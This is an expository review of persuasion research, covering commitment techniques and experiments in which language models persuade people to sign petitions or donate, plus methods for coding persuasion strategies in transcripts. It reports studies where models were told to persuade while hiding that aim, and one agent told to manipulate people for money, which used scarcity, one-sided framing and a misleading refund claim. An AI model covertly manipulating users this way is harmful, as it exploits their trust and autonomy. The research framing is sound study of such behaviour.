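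That is close to what the charity's agent does to Maya. The same requester asks her to agree about the winter and then, moments later, asks for money. So far, she has only agreed with a statement that few people would dispute. But agreeing takes so little effort that she may not feel she has done the agent a favour, and Howard's callers sold more cookies by asking people how they felt just before making the request. A fundraiser following the evidence on foot-in-the-door would get Maya to sign a petition and then have a colleague ask her for money a few days later.

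Anyone who runs such a test must also count everyone who received the first request, including those who refused it. People who sign petitions are probably more generous than people who don't, so if the charity compared its signers with the general public, it would find that signers give more even if signing had no effect.

### Plans for carrying out a decision

The three sequences are mostly used to get someone to agree. But even after Maya promises a charity that she will donate on payday, she may forget, or be too tired that evening to look for her card.

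The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called an implementation intention, which is a plan in the form "when X happens, I will do Y". Maya could decide that when her wages arrive on Friday, she will open the charity's page before making breakfast. The plan ties the action to something she is bound to notice, so she doesn't have to remember the promise or decide again at the time. It helps only if she already intends to donate.

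Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans increased the achievement of goals by 0.65 standard deviations on average, which is large for this area of research. Large field trials have found smaller effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested versions of a notice that a company sent its employees about free flu vaccinations. Of the employees who got the ordinary notice, 33.1% got vaccinated. Adding a space to write down a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points, or only about 0.1 standard deviations. A space for the date alone raised it by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

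The trial included everyone who received the notice, whether or not they read it or wrote anything in the space, which would shrink any effect. In the laboratory, participants usually form the plan while the experimenter waits.

David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested voting plans by telephone before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania. Callers asked some people what time they would vote, where they would be coming from, and what they would be doing beforehand. Among people who took the call, these questions increased turnout by about 4 percentage points, while an ordinary call encouraging them to vote had no reliable effect. The increase was concentrated among people with no other eligible voters in their household. Nickerson and Rogers suggested that people who live with other voters may already have made a plan together.

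### Pledges

A plan helps people remember and act, while a pledge gives them a reason not to back out, particularly if other people know about it. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while the rest of a group gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own judgement, knowing that the experimenter would see it, gave in to the group much less than those who wrote nothing. Those who wrote their judgement on a child's pad and immediately erased it fell in between.

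That experiment was about resisting pressure, but later researchers have also used commitments to get people to do things. Katie Baca-Motes and colleagues asked hotel guests at check-in to commit to reusing their towels, and gave them a lapel pin to wear. Guests who made a specific commitment and received the pin were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. The pin was both a reminder and a public sign of the commitment, so how much the promise itself contributed is unclear.

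Sarah Cotterill, Peter John and Liz Richardson came closer to separating the effect of a pledge from the effect of publicity. They asked households in Manchester to donate second-hand books for school libraries in Africa. Asking people to pledge a book beforehand made no reliable difference on its own. When the researchers also promised to display donors' names locally, the proportion of households that gave rose from 7.3% to 8.9%. An agent that gets a user to type "I promise" in a private chat is relying on a pledge without publicity, which made no reliable difference in this study.

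In 2021 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a famous 2012 paper which had reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. Governments and companies had taken an interest because the change costs nothing. Before the retraction, several of the original researchers failed to reproduce the effect in larger experiments. The journal acted after outside investigators showed that the paper's field study contained fabricated data.

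### Identity labels

If a small favour works through self-perception, because the target concludes that she is helpful, a persuader could just tell her that she is. In 1973 Robert Kraut had a fundraiser call some donors generous as they gave. They later gave more to a second charity than donors who had received no label. People who refused and were called uncharitable gave less than those who refused and received no label. In Burger and Caldwell's experiment, too, telling participants that they were helpful had the opposite effect to giving them a dollar.

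Christopher Bryan and colleagues tested a much subtler label in a study published in 2011. Shortly before an election, they gave registered voters a survey that asked how important it was to them either "to be a voter" or "to vote". They expected the noun to work better because it presents voting as a way to become a certain kind of person. In the 2008 presidential election in California, official records showed that 95.5% of the noun group voted, compared with 81.8% of the verb group. In New Jersey a year later, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

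An 11-point gain from changing a few words would be surprisingly large, since the plan-making calls in Pennsylvania raised turnout by about 4 points with a whole conversation. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with thousands of people across several states and found no difference in turnout between the noun and verb wordings. Bryan's team objected that these were low-profile primaries, in which being a voter might not seem like much to aspire to. Gerber, Gregory Huber and Albert Fang then tested the wording in elections for governor and again reported no effect.

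In 2019, Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien reanalysed the data from that last test. They argued that the result depended on how the replicators had set up their statistical model, and that most reasonable choices showed some benefit from the noun. Even if they are right, the effect is much smaller than the original one and depends on the election. The effect of Kraut's labels seemed more reliable, perhaps because his fundraiser praised people for something they had just done, while the wording of Bryan's survey only hinted at something they might like to be.

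## Commitment requests by language models

A person who signs a petition for a canvasser may feel obliged to the canvasser to act consistently, or she may conclude that she is someone who helps. People may not feel this obligation to software. Researchers began testing whether they do with scripted chatbots and robots, before language models were in wide use.

### Scripted chatbots and robots

In a 2020 experiment, people in Germany asked an online-banking chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The chatbot answered, then asked whether they would fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. With some people, it first asked for a rating of one to five stars. Of those who gave the rating, 77% agreed to the questionnaire, compared with 63% of those who received only the larger request. Another version of the chatbot introduced itself as Alex, made small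 talk and responded to how people said they were. With that version, 95% of those who gave the rating agreed to the questionnaire, compared with 84% of those who received only the larger request.

These percentages leave out 22 people who refused to give a rating, which probably makes foot-in-the-door look too effective. If the groups were of similar size and all 22 had also refused the questionnaire, asking for a star rating first would not have raised agreement. The small talk result doesn't have this problem, and small talk raised agreement by more.

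*Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann et al., 2023) describes two experiments with robots. In Lee and Liang's experiment, foot-in-the-door had a strong effect regardless of how credible people found the robot. In Sandoval and colleagues' experiment, a robot asked for a small favour during a game of rock-paper-scissors, and afterwards for help with another task. People who had been offered money for the favour helped less with the later task. Burger and Caldwell's paid petition signers behaved in the same way, although people in the robot experiment may also have helped less because they thought a robot offering bribes was faulty.

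Büttner and colleagues tested door-in-the-face in the pedestrian zone of Goslar, Germany. A robot asked 53 passers-by to spend two hours a week for two years introducing international students to German culture. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single event. It asked another 49 people only about the single event.

The technique depends on people refusing the first request, but 13 of the 53 people in the first group accepted it. The robot had asked only whether they could imagine helping "in principle", so agreeing committed them to little. In the first group, 42% agreed to one of the two requests, and in the second group, 51% agreed to the single event, a difference that could be due to chance. Büttner and colleagues point out that the 13 would probably have agreed to the smaller request too, so the 23% agreement among the other 40 is weak evidence that the technique backfired.

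A language model can generate requests for commitment during a conversation, while a scripted machine makes only the requests its designers wrote. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined 28 answers that models gave about religion and found appeals to commitment or consistency in 23 of them. Some presented a new faith as a continuation of the person's existing values. Others suggested a small first step, such as reading a sacred text or attending a service. A thoughtful friend might suggest the same things, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone took such a step.

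### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could get people to sign real petitions. Its two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and petitions from organisations such as Save the Children, the Woodland Trust and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Each participant rated their support for one petition on a seven-point scale, talked to a model for about seven minutes, and rated their support again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

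Everyone, including the control group, then had a chance to sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and clicked the button to sign. In many of the experiments between people, saying yes was enough.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8p, out of a bonus of 50p to £4.

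The persuasive conversations were less effective at getting participants to do tedious work. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3p per click, and the conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average. Part of that increase came from the petition on child poverty, and without that petition the difference could have been due to chance.

The second experiment, with 9,950 people in March 2026, compared eight strategies. About 1,000 people talked to a model using each one, and about 2,000 had a control conversation.

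| Strategy | What the model had to do | Increase in signing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | Choose freely among all the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
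| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Show what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Give facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Across all eight strategies, the average increase was 19.7 points, which implies that the four in the middle averaged about 19.

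In commitment escalation, the charity's agent would build on Maya's agreement that nobody should spend the winter in a flooded house. It would ask whether she wants to do something about it, then whether she would sign a petition, and finally whether it could count on her to sign today.

### How much the commitments added

The result for commitment escalation is far too large to be chance. The opportunity to sign can't explain it either, because the control group had the same opportunity. A model that asks for a series of commitments can therefore get many more people to act than one that chats about recycling.

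But the conversation about commitments differed from the one about recycling in other ways too. The model was trying to get a signature, drew people's attention to the petition, and gave them reasons to support it. The 20.6 points measure the effect of the commitments and these other differences together. The gap between this strategy and the others is a better guide to what the commitments added.

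Giving information about the issue, without instructions to build up commitments, produced 16.2 points, so escalation seems to have added about 4. This estimate could be too high or too low. All eight sets of instructions began with the same order to persuade the person to sign, so a model told to give facts may also have asked, "Will you sign?" If so, commitment requests may account for some of the 16.2 points.

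Chance could also account for much of the gap. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Commitment escalation's lead over issue information is at the edge of that margin, and its differences from implementation intentions (0.6 points) and the combined strategy (3.1 points) are within it. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the eight strategies differed overall by more than chance would predict, but this doesn't establish that the third-ranked strategy is better than the fourth.

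Gaps this small are normal in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* puts the typical difference between two versions of a message at a correlation of about 0.10. If a third to a half of people sign, that correlation corresponds to a difference of 9 or 10 percentage points. The best and worst strategies here differ by only 7.5 points.

The first experiment also suggests that the choice of strategy has little effect on signing. Models given a random prompt from a pool of 200 persuasion prompts raised signing by about 13 points, compared with 12 for models prompted to give information about the issue. The same information prompt raised signing by 16 points in the second experiment, so more than half of the improvement between experiments may have come from newer models or different petitions rather than the strategies borrowed from psychology.

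The planning strategy, implementation intentions, may have worked partly as another commitment request. Between people, implementation intentions are thought to work by helping someone remember to act later, but these participants saw the petition within minutes and had little time to forget it. Asking Maya when and how she will sign also assumes that she will, and by answering she more or less promises to do it. If the strategy worked partly in this way, the second and third rows of the table don't represent two separate processes.

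In research on the foot-in-the-door technique, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found that people became less likely to agree when the same person followed a small request immediately with a larger one. The models using commitment escalation moved from one commitment to the next within a few minutes, and there is no sign that this made them less persuasive. Perhaps the early commitments, like Maya's yes about the winter, were too small to feel like favours. A stricter test would give two groups the same facts and the same final request, but ask only one group for the earlier commitments.

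### Changing minds and gaining signatures

Information about the issue was the least effective strategy for gaining signatures, but the most effective, or nearly so, for changing attitudes. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. In the second, the eight strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero, although all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points.

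Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most also gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations compare groups rather than individuals, so they don't rule out that a participant who warmed to a petition became more likely to sign it. They are also imprecise, because a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also gained similar numbers of signatures, so chance variation in those numbers could hide a real relationship.

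Participants' reports of how much they had learned are stronger evidence that signing and attitude change worked differently. In both experiments, the groups that felt they had learned most also changed their attitudes most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The corresponding correlations with signing were slightly negative, at −0.15 and −0.16. This pattern would be unlikely to appear in both experiments if learning mattered as much for signing as for attitudes.

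Packing a conversation with facts is the most reliable known way for a model to change people's political attitudes, but these experiments give no reason to think that it gains extra signatures.

An exploratory analysis suggests that this may be because the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this pattern is not explained by supporters having less room to move up a seven-point scale. They compare it to the distinction political scientists draw between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

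Suppose people sign a petition only if their support is at least 6 out of 7 and something prompts them to act. Facts that raise an opponent's support from 2 to 4 have changed her mind considerably, but she still won't sign. A supporter who starts at 6 may sign because the conversation prompted her to, even if her rating doesn't change. In this example, a strategy could be excellent for changing people's minds and mediocre for getting signatures, or the reverse.

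Commitment requests seem better suited to supporters than to opponents. Commitment escalation starts from a value that the model and the person share, and someone who thinks the petition is a bad idea may never agree to anything beyond that. Maya probably agreed about the winter before the agent asked, so the charity can learn little from her yes about whether it has changed her mind. Saying yes may still make her more likely to act.

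All of these participants were paid, and most stayed to the end of the conversation. Outside a survey, a supporter can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is a bigger obstacle for a campaign than choosing the right strategy. They also note that signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not extend to actions such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

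### Donations against professional canvassers

The comparison of AI with expert persuaders described earlier ended with an experiment on giving. Hackenburg and colleagues paid 18 canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group talked to a model about something non-political.

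| Persuader | Participants | Increase in share of £1 given (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Each point is worth a penny per person, so the model raised about 21p more per person than the control conversation, and the canvassers raised about 7p more than the control. The model persuaded a larger share of people to give something than the canvassers did, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave about 13p more each.

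The researchers had told the model to use one strategy, explaining what individual donations achieve, because it had worked in the petition experiments. The canvassers could choose their own approach, and they were typing instead of talking to people in the street. The model was the better fundraiser in a text chat, but given these differences, the result does not show that information about impact was the reason.

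### What ratings of commitment measure

To find out how the model persuaded people, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants after the conversation how strongly they had felt processes such as being committed or being informed. These mechanism ratings used two questions for each of seven mechanisms, which matched the seven single strategies in the petition experiment. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions.

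The lead was 10.3 points for information about impact, the only strategy the model was instructed to use. It was larger for commitment escalation (12.6 points) and implementation intentions (15.0 points). Taken literally, the ratings would imply that the model was better at asking for commitments and plans than at using the strategy it was assigned.

A model instructed to explain the impact of a donation could also ask, "Can I count on you?", and fundraising conversations tend to lead to a question like this. Researchers would have to read the transcripts to know how often the model asked one.

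People's ratings may also reflect their general impression of the conversation. They found the model more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better at arguing than the canvassers, and someone who comes away convinced may agree with almost any favourable statement about the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this may partly explain the uniformly higher ratings. But a general impression alone would not obviously produce a larger gap for planning than for information, so the ratings may contain some evidence about what the model did.

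The petition experiment supports that more moderate view. Each strategy generally received its highest rating for the mechanism it was meant to trigger, which suggests that people can tell when they are being asked for a pledge rather than given facts. But the combined strategy scored high on nearly every mechanism, which Hackenburg and colleagues took as a sign that the model was using several techniques at once. The combined strategy also gained the most signatures, and participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to sign. Some may have concluded that they must have felt committed because they had just signed. Self-perception could therefore have influenced the ratings even if it had no part in the signing.

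Researchers who test campaign messages have a similar problem. Messages that seem effective do tend to persuade somewhat better, but people might agree with a message because it impressed them, or be impressed because they agree. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* examined this in two surveys of about 200 people each, using messages designed to frighten people, and the results favoured the first explanation. A feeling of commitment might likewise come before a donation and help to cause it, but the surveys asked whether a message was effective, not whether it made someone feel committed.

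Asking people how committed they feel before they see the donation page would stop them from inferring that feeling from their gift, although the question itself might act as a commitment request. Later donations can also be checked. If talking to the model had left people with a lasting sense that they were donors to Save the Children, they should have given more when Hackenburg and colleagues offered them a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave then.

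## Identifying persuasion strategies in what a model writes

To find out how often a model asked for a commitment, researchers have to count the requests in the transcripts, because people's reports of feeling committed after a conversation don't show this. The count measures propensity, meaning how often a model uses a given strategy, whether or not the strategy works. A large experiment produces more text than a research team can read closely, so researchers usually label a sample by hand and have a language model label the rest.

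### From transcripts to labels

Researchers first have to choose whether to label sentences, turns or whole conversations. A turn is everything one speaker writes before the other replies. Wang and colleagues labelled single sentences because half of the turns in their dialogues contained more than two sentences with different meanings. Labelling whole turns keeps more of the context, but one label may then have to cover both a compliment and a statistic. Labelling whole conversations is usually too coarse. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) relabelled all 1,017 PersuasionForGood dialogues and found appeals to norms, morality or values in 72% of them, so the presence of such an appeal does little to distinguish one dialogue from another.

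The next step is to write a codebook, which defines each strategy, describes its typical wording and gives rules for borderline cases. Petrova and colleagues began with 45 strategies and reduced them to 41 after a trial run, because coders could hardly tell some apart, such as moral appeals and appeals to values. A codebook for the charity's agent would need a rule for whether the auditor's 91p counts as credibility, evidence or both. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) avoids that choice by marking appeals to logic, emotion and credibility separately as present or absent, so one reply can have all three.

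Then at least two people label the same sample independently. Wang and colleagues' four coders each labelled ten conversations, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. They practised on five more until they agreed well on every category, then divided up the rest. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, had only one coder, so nobody can tell whether another person using the same codebook would have chosen the same labels.

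### Agreement on a rare strategy

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of turns that two coders label the same way, but this is misleading when a strategy is rare. For example, if two coders look for appeals to guilt in 200 of the charity agent's turns and each finds only a few, they could agree on most turns without ever agreeing on which ones contain an appeal.

| | Coder B marks guilt | Coder B does not | Total |
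| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A marks guilt | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A does not | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 190 of the 200 turns (95%), but a coder who marked nothing would also agree with coder A on 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. Coder A marks 5% of turns and coder B marks 6%. If they marked turns at random at those rates, both would mark 0.3% of turns (0.05 × 0.06) and neither would mark 89.3% (0.95 × 0.94), so they would agree on 89.6%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

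κ = (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.054 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the lazy coder would get. On a widely used scale, 0.52 counts as "moderate". If guilt had been common, with both coders marking it in 95 turns and neither marking it in another 95, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.90.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), two people labelled 75 product descriptions. They agreed on 98.7% of them for social proof and 97.3% for personalisation, yet kappa was lower for social proof, at 0.85 against 0.91. The figures imply that they found social proof in only three or four descriptions, so a single disagreement lowered kappa considerably.

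A kappa based on so few cases is also unstable. If both coders in the guilt example had marked two of the turns that only one marked, kappa would have risen from 0.52 to about 0.65. A random sample of 200 turns is therefore too small to test a label that applies to one turn in twenty. Researchers can add turns that probably contain the strategy, but they should report that result separately, because kappa depends on how common the strategy is in the sample.

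### Checking the model that labels the rest

Once people agree, a language model labels the same sample, and the researchers compare its labels with the human ones to see which it wrongly added and which it missed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a human checker accepted 100 of a model's labels and rejected 67, and the model missed 6. The model therefore caught nearly all the strategies, but counting its labels would have overestimated their number by more than half.

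The count of six misses may be too low, because the checker corrected the model's labels instead of labelling the text from scratch. A reviewer can easily accept a plausible label and overlook a missing one. In Petrova and colleagues' study, an expert who reviewed 100 of the labels approved 84, but when three different models labelled the whole corpus independently, all three chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of turns, and the kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54.

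One model found persuaders using guilt in 104 dialogues and the other two in 35 and 36, so estimates of how often they used it would differ by a factor of three. Only 16 dialogues had guilt according to all three models. Whichever model did the labelling, the donation rate was about 23 percentage points lower in dialogues with guilt. This doesn't show that guilt put people off, because persuaders may have turned to it when someone was already refusing.

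Researchers should also avoid using a model to label its own writing, since it might have the same blind spots in both roles. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used GPT-5.1 as its labeller partly because GPT-5.1 was not one of the models it studied.

### An audit that found persuasion almost everywhere

Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday conversations depends on all these choices. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions. A model playing the user continued each conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and one of five models replied. They ran every combination with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

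Without that instruction, the labelling model found at least one technique in nearly all of the models' replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeal was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did.

Relational strategies were more common in replies about mental health. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of these replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and alliance building, affirmation and compliments were also more common.

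Two experts labelled 53 of the models' replies and, after discussing their disagreements, reached a micro-averaged kappa of 0.847 and a macro-averaged kappa of 0.597. The micro-average pools all the decisions about all the techniques. The macro-average is the mean of the kappas for each technique, so a technique that appears twice counts as much as a common one like logical appeal. The gap suggests that the experts agreed less on some of the rarer techniques, so the audit's result for logical appeal is more reliable than its results for techniques that rarely appeared. For human comments, the corresponding kappas were 0.912 and 0.906.

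The labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models in the audit, did worse than the experts. At least one of its labels matched theirs in 98.1% of replies, but its precision was only 58.3%. On the usual definition, this means that neither expert had given about four in ten of its labels. At least one label matched in only 73.3% of human comments, so labelling errors could explain part of the gap between models and people.

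### Persuasion or good advice?

The labelling model's instructions defined the techniques broadly, as their three worked examples show. All three come from a conversation about giving up smoking. One labels an explanation of how nicotine patches work as a logical appeal, and another labels a question about what is making the user think about quitting now as "reflective thinking". None of the examples is a reply with no technique. A pharmacist who explains why you should finish a course of antibiotics may be persuading you, but by this standard so is almost anyone who answers a question with a reason.

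Longer replies are also more likely to contain at least one technique, so a model can score near 100% simply by writing a lot. If half of a model's sentences contained some technique, each independently of the others, 94% of its four-sentence replies and 99.9% of its ten-sentence replies would contain at least one.

The share of replies that use any persuasion technique can't separate a persuasive agent from a helpful one, because it is already 99.96% when nobody has told the model to persuade. An auditor would learn more from changes in the mix of techniques. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points and logical appeal by 8.4, while reflective thinking fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies. The models presented things more selectively and asked fewer questions that might have let users reach their own conclusions.

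Two additions would make such audits easier to interpret. Researchers could run the labelling model on texts not meant to persuade, such as recipes, to measure how often it wrongly finds a strategy. They could also record which position each technique supports or weakens. The coder for *The AI's Poker Face* noted whether a technique supported or weakened what the user had just said. Balanced advice would probably use techniques to support more than one option, whereas an agent with a goal would mostly use them to support that goal.

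### A charity's fundraiser and a con artist

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the mix of persuasion strategies used by two agents. One asked people to give to Save the Children, and the other asked for money for itself, with no cause attached. Participants had an imaginary $100 to spend. A model then labelled each sentence using the broad groups of the Zeng list.

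| Type of strategy | Charity agent | Agent seeking money for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information, such as evidence and logic | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Credibility | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| Relationship | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Commitment | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Biased information, such as framing | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| Scarcity | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Deception | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| No strategy | 52.1% | 47.9% |

The two agents built relationships and asked for commitments at similar rates, so neither strategy would help a listener tell them apart. The charity agent gave far more evidence and credentials, probably because it had a real organisation to talk about. The other agent relied more on scarcity and one-sided information.

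The prompts differed in more than who got the money, so we can't conclude that models switch to these tactics whenever they stand to gain. Fan and colleagues told the charity agent to raise funds for the organisation's mission, and told the other agent to manipulate the person and do anything in its power to get the money. They also warned the second agent's targets not to give their money away easily. A cleaner test would use the same instructions and change only who gets the money.

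The 1% for deception is particularly hard to interpret. One participant agreed to pay because the agent had said the money was refundable. A model that reads only that sentence has no information about whether a refund exists, so it may well label the sentence as a fair exchange. One author checked 210 of the labels and found 88% correct, so the small difference in commitment requests means little.

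### Plans, wording and effects

An agent's messages may not contain the strategies it planned to use. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), models tried to persuade other models about policy in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 members. Before each post, the persuader wrote down its strategy. A separate model then labelled the plan and the post with Cialdini's original six principles.

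Only 72.7% of the principles in a plan also appeared in the post. Social proof fell furthest, from 84.8% of plans to 49.6% of posts, followed by commitment, from 90.2% to 74.7%. An auditor who read only the plans would overestimate how often the targets saw these two principles.

Labelling errors could explain part of the drop. Two people checked the labels on a sample of posts and judged 87.3% of them correct. For social proof the figure was 91%, so mistakes in labelling posts are unlikely to explain a drop of 35 points. But they did not check the labels on plans, and the labelling model may have wrongly labelled a plan as social proof because it mentioned, say, building support. A written plan is also just more text from the model that wrote the post, and may not be what produced the post.

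The targets' messages were an even worse guide to whether they had changed their minds. After each round, the researchers measured every target's position with a multiple-choice question, and many positions shifted considerably. Yet the targets announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages and a softening in 12.4%. Human targets might be more open about changing their minds, but people also have reasons not to admit that someone has persuaded them.

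Intent, wording and effect therefore need separate measures. Suppose the charity's agent plans to build rapport with Maya and writes that night shifts sound exhausting, but she reads this as a hint that she is too tired to think straight. Coders would label both the plan and the message "rapport", but Maya would feel patronised. Or suppose the agent doesn't plan to make Maya feel guilty, but she feels guilty when she reads its facts about flooded families. Coders labelling the wording would mark the message as evidence, and researchers could learn about the guilt only from Maya.

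The right measure depends on the question. To decide whether the charity set out to exploit tired people, an investigator needs evidence of intent. A filter that screens outgoing messages can only check their wording. To learn whether a message changed Maya's mind, researchers have to ask her or watch what she does.

Coders should also label wording without knowing the outcome, because a coder who knows that Maya donated may overestimate how strong the appeals were. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), targets rated their belief from 0 to 100 after every message, while a model separately scored each message for logic, emotion and credibility. This lets researchers match a change in belief to the message just before it. But asking Maya for a rating after every message may remind her that someone is trying to persuade her.

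### Coding a sequence of requests

Labelling one turn at a time misses sequences such as foot-in-the-door, where a small request is followed by a larger one, because neither request reveals the technique on its own. A charity that asks "Would you sign our petition?" may want only a signature, and "Would you give £5 a month?" is an ordinary appeal if nothing came before it.

Other researchers, like Wang and colleagues, use foot-in-the-door as a label for single pieces of text. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) treats it as asking for a small donation. Petrova and colleagues gave their labelling models up to five earlier turns as context, which helps only if the small request came within those turns. In Freedman and Fraser's billboard experiment, the two requests were about two weeks apart.

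A better rule is to label the requests and work out the strategy from their order. For each request, coders would record who asked, what they asked for, and roughly how much of the target's money or time it would take. They would also record whether the target agreed, refused or gave no clear answer, and whether the target had carried out the request yet. They would track each target across conversations and code each new request according to what came before it.

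| What came before | New request | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target agreed to a smaller request | A larger one for the same cause, from anyone | Foot-in-the-door |
| Target refused a larger request | A smaller one from the same requester | Door-in-the-face |
| Target agreed to an action but has not done it | The same action on worse terms | Low-ball |
| Target agreed only with a statement | Any request | Agreement before request |
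| None of these | Any request | Single request |

By this rule, if the agent asks Maya about the winter and then requests £5, the code is "agreement before request", because she has agreed with an opinion but has not yet granted a favour. If she pays the £5 and the agent asks on Thursday for £5 a month, the new request is foot-in-the-door, even if the agent doesn't mention her first gift. If she refuses to give £20 and the agent asks for £5 instead, the code is door-in-the-face.

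Coders still have to judge what counts as a request, whether the target agreed and which request was larger. But these questions are simpler than whether a sentence is foot-in-the-door, and researchers can calculate kappa for each. A program can then apply the table. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a scheme that already provides some of the necessary labels. At each turn, it records the persuader's strategy and whether the target is inclined to reject, hesitate or accept.

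Recording the order also guards against crediting a strategy with something that happened before it. Petrova and colleagues found more donations in dialogues with commitment or reciprocity, but warn that persuaders may have used these strategies after the other person had shown willingness. If Maya has already agreed to donate when the agent asks for a promise, the promise can't be why she agreed. Identifying the moment of agreement also takes judgement. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to identify the turn in which persuasion happened in a sample of PersuasionForGood dialogues, and an author who checked 26 of its choices disagreed with 4.

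The table describes what happened, not what the agent intended, and it leaves out failed attempts. An agent that asks for a signature, gets a refusal and gives up may have been trying foot-in-the-door, but its log contains only one request. Researchers who want to know how often agents attempt the technique would also have to read the agents' plans.

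## Measuring how much a strategy changes belief or behaviour

Once researchers have labelled the strategies in a set of conversations, they can check which ones are associated with successful persuasion. This takes little extra effort because the conversations already exist, but it is a poor way to measure a strategy's effect.

### What goes with a donation

The crudest method is to count the strategies used in successful conversations. In the PersuasionForGood dialogues, appeals to norms, morality or values would do well in such a count because persuaders used them so often, but Petrova and colleagues found that people were not reliably more likely to donate in dialogues that contained one. Reciprocity would look unimportant because only about 52 of the 545 dialogues that ended in a donation contained it, but 72% of the dialogues with reciprocity ended in a donation, compared with 52% of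 those without it.

Petrova and colleagues compared successes with failures across all 1,017 dialogues. The types of strategy a persuader used did little to help predict whether the other person would donate. The strategy types scored about 0.015 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). Adding how positive and interested the other person sounded raised the score to about 0.08.

Guilt was the only strategy that clearly went with less giving, and the gap was widest when the guilt came late.

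| First appeal to guilt | Dialogues | Ended in a donation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the conversation | 37 | 45.9% |
| In the middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| None | 913 | 56.0% |

This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that persuaders turn to guilt once someone is refusing. The difference between using guilt early and not using it at all could be due to chance.

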